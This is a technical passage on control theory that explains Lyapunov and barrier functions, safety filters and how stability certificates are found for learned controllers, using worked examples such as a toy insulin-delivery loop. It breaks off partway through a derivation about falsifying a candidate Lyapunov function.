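# Lyapunov Guarantees for Learning-Based Control in Medicine and Other Safety-Critical Settings

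## What a Lyapunov function proves about a controlled system

A Lyapunov function is used to prove that a system settles at a chosen target. It assigns a number to every state the system can be in, zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If the equations of motion make this number decrease throughout some region around the target, a system that starts close enough will end up at the target. This can be shown without solving the equations. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov presented the method in his 1892 thesis. Kellett (2015), in *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method*, calls it arguably the most widely used method for analysing stability over the last hundred years.

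The method has a new use now that engineers train neural networks to control machines. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022), a survey of this work, observes that learned controllers perform impressively on hard robotics problems but have no guarantees of safety or stability. Testing only partly makes up for this, because a controller can pass ten thousand trials and still fail from a starting condition that no trial included. A Lyapunov function covers every state in a region, which makes it attractive for insulin pumps and aircraft but also makes the conditions attached to it very important.

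### The parts of a control loop

The plant is the system being controlled, and the controller chooses the input, u, that acts on it. The state, x, is the list of numbers that, together with the inputs, determines how the plant evolves. Under feedback, the controller bases u on measurements of the plant, and the two together form the closed loop.

In automated insulin delivery, the plant is the patient's glucose metabolism. Its state includes the blood glucose concentration and the insulin already infused but not yet active. A sensor under the skin reports glucose every few minutes, and software (the controller) sets the rate of an insulin pump. Lenz points out in *Keeping the Patient in the Loop* that the patient becomes part of the control system in such devices, and that new types of risk emerge as clinicians step back from responding to each change. The US Food and Drug Administration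 (FDA) calls these machines physiologic closed-loop control devices, and its *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives manufacturers recommendations on designing, testing and labelling them.

A pendulum makes a simpler mechanical case. Its state is two numbers, the angle θ from the downward vertical and the angular velocity ω. Suppose a motor at the pivot measures ω and applies a torque −bω, always opposing the motion, with b positive. For a mass m on a light rod of length l under gravity g, the closed loop obeys

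ml² dω/dt = −mgl sin θ − bω.

An equilibrium is a state in which the closed loop remains unless disturbed. The pendulum has two, one hanging straight down and one balanced upright. For the patient, an equilibrium is a steady glucose level together with the insulin rate that holds it there. Engineers usually shift the coordinates so that the target equilibrium is at x = 0 and x measures the deviation from it. If the controller is a function u = π(x), the closed loop is dx/dt = f(x), where f includes the controller.

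### Three strengths of stability

The equilibrium is *stable* if trajectories that start near it stay near it. More precisely, for every positive distance ε there is a positive distance δ such that any trajectory starting within δ of the equilibrium remains within ε of it forever. The hanging position of an undamped pendulum is stable in this sense, even though the pendulum never stops swinging once disturbed.

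*Asymptotic stability* adds convergence: the equilibrium is stable, and trajectories that start close enough also approach it as time goes on. The definition sets no deadline. *Exponential stability* sets one, by requiring constants C and λ, both positive, with

|x(t)| ≤ C |x(0)| e^(−λt).

The same bound holds when the state moves in discrete time steps k = 0, 1, 2, ..., with k in place of t, as in *LILAD* (2025), a paper on learned models of dynamics.

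Definitions of "asymptotically stable" vary in a way that matters for safety. Dawson and colleagues define it as convergence alone and note that this does not imply stability. *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) uses the stricter definition above. With convergence alone, a trajectory that starts very near the target can move far away before coming back. For example, a patient's glucose could start almost on target and fall dangerously low before returning, and the controller would still satisfy the weaker definition.

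### Lyapunov's theorem and the reason it holds

Let D be a region around the equilibrium x = 0, and let V be a smooth function on D that is *positive definite*, meaning V(0) = 0 and V(x) > 0 at every other state in D. As the closed loop moves, V changes at the rate

dV/dt = ∇V(x) · f(x),

the gradient of V times the dynamics. Lyapunov's theorem has two parts. If dV/dt ≤ 0 everywhere in D, the equilibrium is stable. If dV/dt < 0 at every state in D except the equilibrium (dV/dt is then *negative definite*), the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. The right-hand side of the formula contains only V, f and the current state, and so one can check its sign state by state without ever computing a trajectory.

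To prove stability, we consider a small sphere of radius ε around the target. V has a positive minimum α on this sphere. V is continuous and equals zero at the target, so it is below α everywhere close enough to the target. A trajectory that starts there cannot reach the sphere, because V would have to rise to at least α, and V never rises along a trajectory.

The decrease in V also implies convergence. Because V keeps falling but cannot go below zero, it approaches some limit c. If c were positive, the state would stay in a shell bounded away from the target, where V would fall at a rate of at least some γ > 0. V would then eventually drop below c, which contradicts c being the limit. So c is zero and the state approaches the target.

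For a system that moves in steps, x(k+1) = f(x(k)), the difference V(f(x)) − V(x) replaces the derivative, and Bof and colleagues prove both parts with the same reasoning. Unlike a continuous trajectory, a discrete one can leave a region without passing through its boundary, so the proof must also show that the next state lands where V's conditions hold.

Exponential stability needs a stronger inequality, which Tedrake's (2024) MIT course notes, *Underactuated Robotics*, give as dV/dt ≤ −αV for some α > 0. This makes V shrink at least as fast as e^(−αt), but users care about the distance |x|, so Dawson and colleagues also require V to lie between k₁|x|^a and k₂|x|^a for positive constants k₁, k₂ and a. Without these bounds, |x| can shrink more slowly than exponentially. For example, when dx/dt = −x³, the function V = exp(−1/x²), with V(0) = 0, satisfies dV/dt = −2V exactly, but x decays only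 like 1/√t.

Proving *global* asymptotic stability, which covers every starting state, requires V to grow without limit as |x| does. Otherwise a trajectory could go to infinity while V kept decreasing.

### When V only fails to rise

The natural V for the pendulum is its mechanical energy, measured from the bottom:

V = ½ml²ω² + mgl(1 − cos θ).

Its derivative is −bω², which is never positive but is zero whenever ω = 0, including at the top of every swing, when the pendulum is away from its target. The derivative is therefore only *negative semidefinite*, so the theorem guarantees stability but not convergence. Convergence can't follow from this condition alone, because the condition also holds when b = 0, and the pendulum then swings forever.

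The damped pendulum still settles because it cannot stay at the top of a swing. Gravity starts it moving again, and the motor resumes draining energy. The American mathematician Joseph LaSalle generalized this observation. An invariant set is one that trajectories starting inside it never leave. If trajectories stay inside a bounded set on which dV/dt ≤ 0, each of them approaches the largest invariant set within the states where dV/dt = 0. For the pendulum, the only states with ω = 0 at which the system can remain are the two equilibria. The upright one has energy V = 2mgl, so a pendulum that starts with less energy than that can only settle at the bottom.

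The invariance principle depends on equations that do not change with time. LaSalle (1968), in *An Invariance Principle in the Theory of Stability*, gives a counterexample in which a mass on a spring has damping that keeps growing: d²x/dt² + (2 + e^t) dx/dt + x = 0. The energy never rises and the velocity goes to zero, but one solution is x = 1 + e^(−t), which approaches 1 instead of 0. The damping grows too fast for the spring to pull the mass back to 0. LaSalle shows that the mass does converge to 0 if the damping has an upper limit. The principle may therefore fail for any controller whose parameters drift during use, because the plant is then under a time-varying control law.

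### A system small enough to check by hand

Consider a plant with a single state and the dynamics dx/dt = x³ + u. Without control the origin is unstable, and every non-zero start runs away. The controller u = −x gives the closed loop

dx/dt = x³ − x.

Tedrake uses the same closed loop as a teaching example. Take V = x²/2. Its gradient is x, so

dV/dt = x(x³ − x) = x⁴ − x² = −x²(1 − x²).

This is negative for 0 < |x| < 1, zero at x = 0 and x = ±1, and positive for |x| > 1. The origin is therefore asymptotically stable, and V also gives information about how far from the origin the system can start and still converge to it.

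A *sublevel set* of V is the set of states where V is below a chosen value. Here V < 0.32 is the interval |x| < 0.8, and V < 1/2 is |x| < 1. V falls everywhere in these intervals except at the origin, so a trajectory that starts in one of them cannot leave it. A set with this property is called *forward invariant*. Barrier functions, which mark off permitted states, prove invariance with a related rate condition. The *region of attraction* is the set of starting states from which the closed loop converges to the equilibrium. It contains every bounded sublevel set on which dV/dt is negative definite.

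That last statement depends on the sublevel set because, with two or more state variables, a trajectory can start where V is falling, move into states where V rises, and escape. The certified region must therefore be one that the trajectory cannot leave, which often makes it much smaller than the true region of attraction.

In this example nothing goes to waste. The equation has an exact solution,

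x(t)² = 1 / (1 + (1/x(0)² − 1) e^(2t)),

and it confirms that the region of attraction is exactly |x| < 1. From 0.9 the state falls to about 0.60 after one unit of time and 0.10 after three. From 1.1 the denominator reaches zero at t ≈ 0.88, so the state does not merely drift away: it becomes infinite in finite time. LaSalle cautions that such finite escape is always possible unless some condition rules it out. No cleverer V could extend the certificate, because ±1 are themselves equilibria and a trajectory that starts at one of them never moves.

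The rate of convergence also depends on where the system starts. For |x| ≤ 0.9 the factor 1 − x² is at least 0.19, which gives dV/dt ≤ −0.38V and hence |x(t)| ≤ |x(0)| e^(−0.19t). The provable rate shrinks towards zero as the starting point gets closer to the edge.

### Existence without a recipe

For practical purposes, every stable loop has a Lyapunov function, so requiring a Lyapunov proof does not, in principle, rule out any stable design. The theorems that establish this are called converse theorems because they start from stability and show that V exists. Kellett traces their history. José Luis Massera proved the first one for asymptotic stability, covering systems whose equations are continuously differentiable and either fixed or periodic in time. In 1955 Jaroslav Kurzweil and Massera submitted papers within two months of each other showing that an infinitely differentiable V exists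 when the dynamics are continuous and the stability is global and uniform in the starting time. Massera also assumed that each starting state has a single solution.

The proofs, however, build V out of the trajectories. Massera's construction adds up some function of the distance from the target along the whole future path. Applied to the running example with the function 2x², it gives

V(x) = ∫₀^∞ 2x(t)² dt = −ln(1 − x²),

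a perfectly good Lyapunov function whose derivative is −2x² and which climbs to infinity exactly at the boundary |x| = 1. But the calculation used the exact solution, and anyone who has the exact solution has no need of V. For linear systems there is a way round this, because a quadratic V comes out of a matrix equation that standard software solves. Nonlinear systems have no comparable general method.

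A stable system may not have a Lyapunov function of a convenient form. When the dynamics are polynomial, the usual first guess is a polynomial. *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (2013) presents a system that is arguably the simplest after a linear one. A Lyapunov function containing a logarithm proves that the system is globally asymptotically stable, but no polynomial of any degree is a Lyapunov function for it. *On the Difficulty of Deciding Asymptotic Stability of Cubic Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2011) had conjectured that this could not happen for homogeneous systems, in which every term of the dynamics has the same degree.

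Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, refuted the conjecture with a two-variable cubic system and had the proof assistant Lean check the main result. In terms of distance r and angle θ their system is

dr/dt = r³(−1 + 5 cos 2θ), dθ/dt = r².

The state circles the origin, moving outward in some directions and inward in others, with a net inward motion on average. Integrating the two equations shows that r grows about 34-fold on one outward stretch before it shrinks again. A Lyapunov function must decrease steadily even while r grows. The function r² exp(−5 sin 2θ) does so, but no polynomial of any degree can, because it cannot vary steeply enough with the angle. The system also shows that the state of an asymptotically stable system can move much farther from the origin before converging to it.

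This is less of a problem for real controllers than it might seem, because most engineers want exponential convergence on a bounded region. The 2013 paper also cites a result by Matthew Peet that locally exponentially stable polynomial systems do have polynomial Lyapunov functions on bounded regions. The cubic counterexample falls outside that result only because it converges more slowly than exponentially.

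The computation needed to find a Lyapunov function is a harder limit. *Complexity of Ten Decision Problems in Continuous Time Dynamical Systems* (Ahmadi, Majumdar and Tedrake, 2012) shows that for polynomial dynamics, typically of degree three, no algorithm can always decide in polynomial time whether an equilibrium is stable, or even whether a quadratic Lyapunov function exists, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. These results describe the worst case, and the running example took only one line. But they do mean that a failed search proves nothing by itself, since the loop may be unstable or the search may have covered the wrong functions.

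### What every use of the theorem assumes

The theorem is about the equations, and it carries over to the patient or the machine only on certain assumptions.

- The dynamics are known. The derivative of V contains f, so an error in f (or a disturbance missing from it) can turn a negative number positive.
- The controller has the whole state. Dawson and colleagues make this assumption explicitly in their definitions. An insulin controller receives a glucose reading and must estimate the insulin still to act.
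- The plant receives exactly the input that the controller commands. Suppose the actuator in the running example can deliver at most 0.5 in either direction. Beyond |x| = 0.5 the control no longer grows, and the cubic term overpowers it once |x|³ exceeds 0.5. The region of attraction shrinks from |x| < 1 to about |x| < 0.79. An insulin pump has a harsher limit, since it can add insulin but cannot take any out.
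- The state starts inside the certified region and nothing pushes it out. The proof is silent about 1.1, and in this case silence covers a catastrophe.

### Three kinds of learning controller

Learning enters a control loop in different ways, and each changes what f is.

Some controllers are *trained and then fixed*. A neural network learns from data or simulation, and its weights stay constant in use. However complicated the network, u = π(x) is an ordinary function, so the theorem applies unchanged. The hard part is finding V and checking its conditions when π has thousands of parameters. Many of the methods that Dawson and colleagues survey search for a policy and its proof together, by training the controller alongside a second network for V.

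Other controllers keep *adapting in use*. An insulin controller, for example, might keep adjusting its estimate of how strongly a patient responds to insulin. Because its parameters change over time, the state must include them along with the plant's variables, and V must account for both. In the standard constructions, dV/dt is only negative semidefinite because it contains the tracking error but not the parameter error. One can therefore often prove that the plant settles without proving that the controller has learned the right parameter values.

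*Reinforcement learning* trains a controller by trying actions, recording a numerical reward and adjusting the policy to collect more of it. A controller can earn a high average reward and still fail from rare starting states, so the reward is no substitute for a certificate. Tedrake notes, however, that the optimal cost-to-go, the total future cost under the best possible policy, falls along trajectories at exactly the rate at which cost accrues, and so can serve as a Lyapunov function when that cost is never negative. Reinforcement learning algorithms commonly estimate the optimal cost-to-go, but the guarantee fails at any state where the estimate has the wrong slope. While training runs on the real plant, each update changes the policy, and a proof for one policy need not hold for the next. If training happens in simulation and then stops, the result is a fixed controller, and the proof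 does not depend on how it was trained.

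## Stating what is to be guaranteed

Asymptotic stability fixes where a trajectory ends, but it sets no limit on what happens along the way. Take a toy model of automated insulin delivery with a target of 110 mg/dL. Let y be the deviation of glucose from the target, and suppose the closed loop obeys

y″ + 0.4y′ + y = 0,

where primes are time derivatives and time is scaled so that an undamped swing would take 2π units. The function V = ½(y² + y′²) has derivative −0.4(y′)². As with the pendulum, LaSalle's principle then gives asymptotic stability, here from every starting state.

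If the patient starts at 210 mg/dL with glucose neither rising nor falling, y starts at 100 and the solution is a decaying oscillation. Its damping ratio ζ is half the coefficient of y′, and the first swing past the target is a fraction exp(−πζ/√(1 − ζ²)) of the starting deviation. For ζ = 0.2 that fraction is 53%, so glucose drops to about 57 mg/dL before it recovers, which is below the usual hypoglycaemia limit of 70. The loop harms the patient even though it is stable by every definition in the previous section.

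For glucose to stay above 70 mg/dL, the swing must be at most 40% of the starting deviation, which requires a damping ratio of about 0.28. The required ratio depends on the starting glucose, and from 260 mg/dL it would be about 0.39.

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) describes the difference using terms from program verification, where safety means that bad things never happen and liveness means that good things eventually do. Staying above 70 is a safety property, so it needs a separate proof from asymptotic stability, which is a liveness property.

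### Barrier functions

A barrier function h marks the permitted states by its sign: h ≥ 0 inside the permitted set and h < 0 outside. For the glucose limit, h = y + 40, which is simply glucose minus 70. (Some authors, including Dawson and colleagues, use the opposite sign.)

Nagumo worked out in the 1940s what keeps a trajectory inside such a set. Provided the gradient of h is not zero on the boundary, the set is forward invariant exactly when dh/dt ≥ 0 at every boundary state. The modern rate condition extends this to the interior:

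dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0, commonly γh for some positive γ. With that choice h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt), so a trajectory that starts inside can approach the boundary but not cross it. The system may move towards danger, but it must slow down as it gets closer.

Earlier versions required dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere. For the glucose limit, this would forbid glucose from ever falling, even from 300. The newer condition is much less restrictive. Ames and colleagues report that, for closed and bounded sets, if some controller keeps the set invariant, then h satisfies the condition for some α. The condition also pushes the state back toward the set after noise or model error has moved it outside, because h is then negative, −α(h) is positive, and h has to rise.

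A Lyapunov function can also prove safety, but conservatively. In the glucose model, V never rises, so a trajectory that starts with y² + y′² ≤ 1600 never deviates by more than 40. This proves safety for starts at a steady glucose level of up to 150 mg/dL, although such starts are safe up to about 186. The proof falls short because it also requires every smaller sublevel set to be invariant, which safety does not.

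### When the input is still to be chosen

Both conditions so far apply to a finished closed loop. Before the controller is settled, we can ask whether a suitable input exists. Write the plant as dx/dt = a(x) + b(x)u, with the input entering linearly. V is a *control-Lyapunov function* if it is positive definite and at every state some available u satisfies

∇V · (a + bu) ≤ −cV

for a fixed c > 0 (a more general decreasing function of V can replace −cV). Likewise, h is a *control barrier function* if at every state some available u satisfies ∇h · (a + bu) ≥ −α(h). These are statements about the plant and its actuators. Each guarantees a suitable input for its own purpose, and nothing ensures that one input serves both.

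### The filter, step by step

A learned controller can be wrapped in a *safety filter* that corrects its commands. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed the version that combines the two conditions. At each control step:

1. The learned controller receives the state x and proposes a command u_L.
2. The filter evaluates a, b and the gradients of h and V at x. These are now just numbers, so each condition becomes a linear inequality in u.
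3. The filter finds the u that minimises |u − u_L|² subject to those inequalities, and sends it to the actuator.

Minimizing a quadratic objective under linear constraints is a *quadratic program*, which standard software solves quickly. When the barrier condition is the only constraint, a formula gives the solution. If u_L satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. If u_L falls short by s, the filter adds s(∇h · b)ᵀ/|∇h · b|², the smallest correction that makes up the shortfall.

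In the running example, dx/dt = x³ + u, suppose that only states with x ≤ 0.8 are permitted. Take h = 0.8 − x and α(h) = h. The barrier condition becomes

u ≤ 0.8 − x − x³.

Suppose a badly trained network always commands u = 0.2. At x = 0.3 the bound is 0.473, so the filter leaves the command unchanged. At x = 0.6 the bound is −0.016, so the filter sends −0.016 instead. At x = 0.8 it sends −0.512, just enough to cancel the cubic term.

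The filter is attractive for learned control mainly because its safety argument depends on h, the plant model and the state measurement, not on the network's internals. The argument also requires the filtered command to vary smoothly enough with the state for the closed loop to have well-defined solutions. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) gives conditions for this.

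### Why the stability condition gets slack, and what it costs

Suppose a robot's target lies directly behind an obstacle. The stability condition may require it to move forward and the barrier condition may forbid it, in which case no u satisfies both. The usual remedy is to relax stability and keep safety strict:

minimise |u − u_L|² + pδ²
subject to ∇V · (a + bu) ≤ −cV + δ and ∇h · (a + bu) ≥ −α(h).

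The slack δ measures how far the decrease in V falls short of what is required, and p is the penalty weight on δ. If h is a control barrier function, this program always has a solution.

The first cost is easy to overlook: the program uses slack even where there is no conflict. Tan and Dimarogonas (2021), in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, solve the program explicitly, with u_L = 0, and their formulas show that δ is positive whenever the stability condition forces a correction. In the running example with V = x²/2, c = 1 and no barrier, the strict condition gives dx/dt = −x/2. With slack, the closed loop is

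dx/dt = −(1/2 − 1/p) x³ / (1/p + x²).

For p > 2, the state still converges, but near the target it converges more slowly than exponentially, even though the condition specified exponential decay. For p < 2, the state moves away from the target. The controller is then unstable despite being built from a valid control-Lyapunov function, because the penalty on slack is too small.

The second drawback is that the loop can settle at a point other than the target. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, show this for a point in the plane whose velocity is the input. The target is the origin, V = ½(6x₁² + x₂²), and the obstacle is a disc of radius 1.5 centred at (0, 3). At the top of the disc, (0, 4.5), V falls only if the point moves down, into the obstacle. Moving sideways around the disc raises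 V at first, because V is so steep in x₁. The program therefore selects u = 0 and accepts the slack penalty, and nearby trajectories converge to this point. In their simulation, even a trajectory that started at (4, 4), well clear of the disc, did not reach the origin. If V were round, ½(x₁² + x₂²), moving sideways would lower it and almost every trajectory would get around the disc.

Raising p does not remove this equilibrium, because the barrier blocks the only direction in which V falls. Reis and colleagues instead add a constraint that rotates V as the state nears the obstacle. Tan and Dimarogonas object that Reis and colleagues only assumed this modified program has a solution. Tan and Dimarogonas's version needs no extra assumptions and makes the origin locally asymptotically stable, but it removes only one type of unwanted equilibrium on the boundary. Dawson and colleagues describe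 a robot that temporarily drops the Lyapunov condition and follows the obstacle's edge until V can fall again.

Leaving V out of the program does not avoid the problem either. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses how filtered systems can develop unwanted equilibria, unbounded trajectories or limit cycles. Keeping the filter inactive near the target can protect at least that neighbourhood. In *Advanced safety filter based on SOS Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions*, Schneeberger, Mastellone and Dörfler (2024) build a filter that leaves the existing controller unchanged throughout a nominal region, and demonstrate it on a power converter.

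### When the input acts through other states

With an input added, the glucose model becomes y″ + 0.4y′ + y = u. A positive u pushes glucose up, which a pump achieves by delivering less insulin than its background rate. If h = y + 40, then dh/dt = y′, which does not contain u. The controller can change how quickly the fall speeds up or slows down, but not the current rate of fall, so the filter has nothing to adjust. Most position limits in robotics have the same problem. The problem is worse with real insulin, which passes through several stages before it lowers glucose.

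The *exponential barrier functions* in the 2019 overview by Ames and colleagues deal with this by differentiating until the input appears. Define h₁ = dh/dt + k₁h with k₁ > 0. If h and h₁ both start non-negative and h₁ stays so, then h does too. The filter therefore enforces dh₁/dt ≥ −k₂h₁, which does contain u. With k₁ = k₂ = 1 the condition works out to

u ≥ −1.6y′ − 40.

If the original controller adds no input (u_L = 0), the filter acts when glucose falls faster than 25 mg/dL per unit of scaled time. From the steady start at 210 mg/dL, it begins to act at about 207, and the lowest glucose is about 89 instead of 57. The filter acts long before glucose nears the limit because it affects glucose through another state.

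It also shrinks the set of starting states the guarantee covers. A patient at 80 mg/dL whose glucose is falling by 15 mg/dL per unit of time is in a permitted state, but h₁ = −15 + 10 = −5 is negative, so the guarantee does not apply.

### When the program has no solution

The largest push in that calculation is about 42, which would hold glucose steady at 152 if it continued. The available push has a limit because a pump can't deliver less than zero insulin. Suppose that limit is 30. The filter then fails when glucose is still at about 196, because glucose is by then falling by 44 per unit of time and no available u satisfies the barrier condition. Yet holding the push at 30 from that moment would keep glucose above 100, so the condition excluded a safe action.

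The running example can fail for the more basic reason that the actuator is too weak. At x = 0.8 the controller needs an input of −0.512, but the actuator limit from the previous section is 0.5. No controller can then keep x ≤ 0.8 invariant, so the permitted set has to shrink.

Adding slack to the barrier condition would restore a solution in both cases, but it would give up the guarantee where it matters. Establishing in advance that the program always has a solution is better. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) provides tests for linear plants with linear limits, like the glucose model. These tests certify that a solution exists throughout a region and identify conflicts that no choice of the final gain (here k₂) can remove.

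For nonlinear plants, Ames and colleagues describe how to build a barrier function from a backup controller, such as one that suspends insulin. Let h(x) be the smallest margin above the limit along the trajectory that starts at x and follows the backup. Wherever h ≥ 0, the backup's command satisfies the barrier condition (given some smoothness), so the program always has a solution there. Computing h and its gradient is difficult because it usually requires simulating ahead from each state, and it gets harder as the number of state variables grows.

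### Learned barrier functions

Engineers increasingly train a neural network to serve as h. In one example, Dawson and colleagues trained a network for a satellite that has to stay within a band of distances from another. They sampled 100,000 states and trained the network to have the right sign on safe and unsafe states and to keep the slack required in the filter as small as possible. A low training loss shows that the conditions roughly hold at the samples, but they may fail at states in between. The trained h is therefore only a candidate until a verifier, a program that proves inequalities over whole regions, has confirmed it.

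Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2025) include that proof step in a tool that trains controllers and certificates together, which they tested on 26 benchmarks in *A general framework for verification and control of dynamical models*. They fix the controller before checking, because verifying a control barrier function directly means proving that a good input exists for every state, and they expect this to scale poorly with their solvers. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) still describes poor scaling and restrictive assumptions as problems with many earlier methods, and presents a faster verifier that runs on graphics processors and handles both Lyapunov and barrier conditions. A learned barrier can therefore be used in a proof, but the guarantee covers only the region and the model that the verifier checked.

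### What a complete claim names

The claim that a controller is "provably safe and stable" must specify the sets of states it covers before anyone can prove it. Edwards and colleagues show how much the guarantee depends on these sets. Guaranteeing convergence from a given set of initial states requires a certified sublevel set that contains all of them. A proof that the state reaches a goal region while avoiding unsafe states does not show that it stays there, so it could later leave the region and become unsafe.

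The table sets out a full claim for the original glucose loop, without the filter. The claim's conclusion would be that glucose converges to the target and never falls below 70.

| What the claim must name | For the toy glucose loop |
|---|---|
| Target | 110 mg/dL |
| Permitted states | Glucose of at least 70 mg/dL |
| Starting region | Steady glucose between 70 and 186 mg/dL |
| Plant model | The equation that, with the controller included, gives y″ + 0.4y′ + y = 0 |
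| Range of patients or operating conditions | One patient, with a damping coefficient of exactly 0.4 |
| Disturbance bound | Zero: no meals, no exercise |
| Actuator limits | None reached: the pump delivers every command |
| Measurement and sampling | Exact, continuous readings of glucose and its rate of change |

As written out here, the claim is true but nearly useless, because the last four rows describe no real patient or device. Relaxing one entry also changes others. If the damping coefficient can be as low as 0.3 in some patients, the highest safe starting glucose drops from 186 to about 174 mg/dL. If the coefficient stays at 0.4 but exercise exerts a constant pull that would by itself lower glucose by 10 mg/dL, the highest safe starting glucose drops to about 157 mg/dL, and the loop settles at 100 instead of 110. Glucose then no longer converges to the target, and one can prove at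 most an ultimate bound, which is a distance from the target within which glucose eventually stays.

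## Finding a Lyapunov function for a trained controller

After specifying a claim's regions and model, one still has to find a function V that proves the claim. This can require anything from solving one small matrix equation to hours of network training. It makes sense to start with the faster methods, partly because the slower ones reuse their results.

### Quadratic functions

For a linear closed loop dx/dt = Ax, try V = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix. Its derivative along trajectories is xᵀ(AᵀP + PA)x. So choose a positive definite matrix Q (one with xᵀQx > 0 at every non-zero x) and solve the *Lyapunov equation*

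AᵀP + PA = −Q.

If the loop is asymptotically stable, the equation has exactly one solution P, which is positive definite, so V is a Lyapunov function with derivative −xᵀQx. If no positive definite P solves the equation, the loop is not asymptotically stable, so a failed search is conclusive for linear systems.

The glucose loop y″ + 0.4y′ + y = 0 has the state (y, y′), and its matrix A has rows (0, 1) and (−1, −0.4). Take Q to be the identity, and let P have diagonal entries p and r and off-diagonal entry q. The matrix equation reduces to

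−2q = −1, 2q − 0.8r = −1, p − 0.4q − r = 0,

so q = 0.5, r = 2.5 and p = 2.7. Hence

V = 2.7y² + yy′ + 2.5(y′)², with dV/dt = −y² − (y′)².

Unlike the energy function used earlier, this V falls everywhere except at the target, and it also gives a convergence rate. The largest eigenvalue of P is 3.11, so dV/dt ≤ −V/3.11, and the deviation shrinks at least as fast as a constant times e^(−0.16t). The true rate is 0.2. However, the new function is slightly worse for proving safety. Its largest sublevel set that stays above 70 mg/dL contains steady starts up to 149 mg/dL, compared with 150 for the energy function and a true limit of 186.

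A trained controller usually makes the loop nonlinear, but the same method works close to the target. A is then the matrix of partial derivatives of f at the equilibrium, which neural network software computes automatically. If every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part, the resulting V is valid in some neighbourhood, and the question is how large that neighbourhood is. In the running example A = −1 gives V = x²/2, which certifies the whole region of attraction. With two states the quadratic usually falls short. A standard test case is the Van der Pol oscillator run backwards in time:

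dx₁/dt = −x₂, dx₂/dt = x₁ + (x₁² − 1)x₂.

Its true region of attraction is the inside of a closed orbit that reaches |x₁| ≈ 2.0. The Lyapunov equation with Q equal to the identity gives V = 1.5x₁² − x₁x₂ + x₂², and V falls throughout the set V < 2.30. That set is an ellipse reaching only |x₁| ≈ 1.36. Other choices of Q give other ellipses, but none can match the true region exactly because it isn't an ellipse.

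### Sum-of-squares polynomials

Polynomials of higher degree allow more shapes. A polynomial that is a sum of squares of polynomials is never negative. Any such polynomial can be written as m(x)ᵀQm(x), where m(x) is a vector of monomials and Q is positive semidefinite. Finding a suitable Q under linear constraints is a *semidefinite program*, a convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve.

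To certify the sublevel set V ≤ ρ, the program looks for a second sum of squares s(x) such that

−dV/dt − s(x)(ρ − V)

is also a sum of squares. Wherever V ≤ ρ, both parts are then non-negative, so V cannot rise. For V = x²/2 and ρ = 1/2 in the running example, s = 2x² makes the expression exactly zero. When V is unknown as well, the product of s and V makes the problem non-convex, and the usual remedy is to alternate between improving s and improving V.

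This method suits polynomial dynamics with few states. If the dynamics are cubic and V has degree four, dV/dt has degree six, and the list m(x) has up to 10 monomials for two states, 84 for six and 1,771 for twenty. With twenty states, Q has about 1.6 million unknown entries. A controller with tanh units is not polynomial, so one would have to approximate it with a polynomial and bound the error. The method also runs into numerical problems. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019) tried sum-of-squares functions on its test systems, and only the function for a pendulum passed a complete check.

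### Networks that are positive by construction

A neural network can represent level sets of almost any shape, but it need not be positive definite. One solution is to build this property into the network. *The Lyapunov Neural Network* (Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2018) replaces the fixed monomials with learned features φ(x) and sets V = φ(x)ᵀφ(x). This V is never negative, and it is zero only at the target if φ maps no other state to zero. To ensure that, each layer's weight matrix contains an invertible block GᵀG + εI, and the activation functions are zero only at zero, as tanh is. This design requires each layer to be at least as wide as the one before it.

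Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025), in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, object that this design rules out tanh. They are mistaken, because tanh is zero only at zero. Their own form is simpler all the same:

V = (φ(x) − φ(0))² + xᵀPx,

where φ is any network with one output and P is positive definite. They take the solution P₁ of the Lyapunov equation, multiply it by a large enough constant α, and subtract the quadratic part that the network contributes near the target. Close to the target V then behaves like αxᵀP₁x, so it provably falls there whatever the weights are, and farther out the network is free to change the shape.

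Richards and colleagues kept the controller fixed and trained only V. Starting from a certified sublevel set, they sampled states in a slightly larger one and simulated them forward. They labeled the states that reached the certified set as safe and trained V to include them in its sublevel set. They then certified the new set on a fine grid, with a margin to cover the states between grid points, and repeated the process. On a simulated pendulum with limited torque, the certified set grew to cover most of the true region of attraction, more than a quadratic or sum-of-squares function covered. The growth was uneven, and the method does not guarantee that it will continue.

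### The learner and the falsifier

Chang and colleagues trained the controller and V together, in a loop that later work still uses:

1. The learner adjusts both by gradient descent to reduce violations of Lyapunov's conditions at N sampled states. The loss is the average of max(0, −V(xᵢ)) + max(0, dV/dt(xᵢ)) over the samples, plus V(0)².
2. The falsifier searches the whole domain, apart from a small ball around the target, for a state where V ≤ 0 or dV/dt ≥ 0. They used dReal, a solver for nonlinear constraints over the real numbers.
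3. If dReal reports such a state, it joins the samples and training resumes.
4. If dReal proves that none exists, the loop stops.

The answers in steps 3 and 4 are not equally reliable. A reported violation may be a numerical artefact, which is harmless because it only adds a training sample. A report of no violation is a proof that none exists. However, the loop may run forever.

The falsifier is indispensable because a loss of zero proves very little. The function V = 0 has zero loss everywhere. A less obvious case comes from the running example, dx/dt = x³ − x, on the domain |x| ≤ 1.2. Let V = x² − x⁴/2. It is positive at every non-zero state in the domain, and

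dV/dt = −2x²(1 − x²)²,

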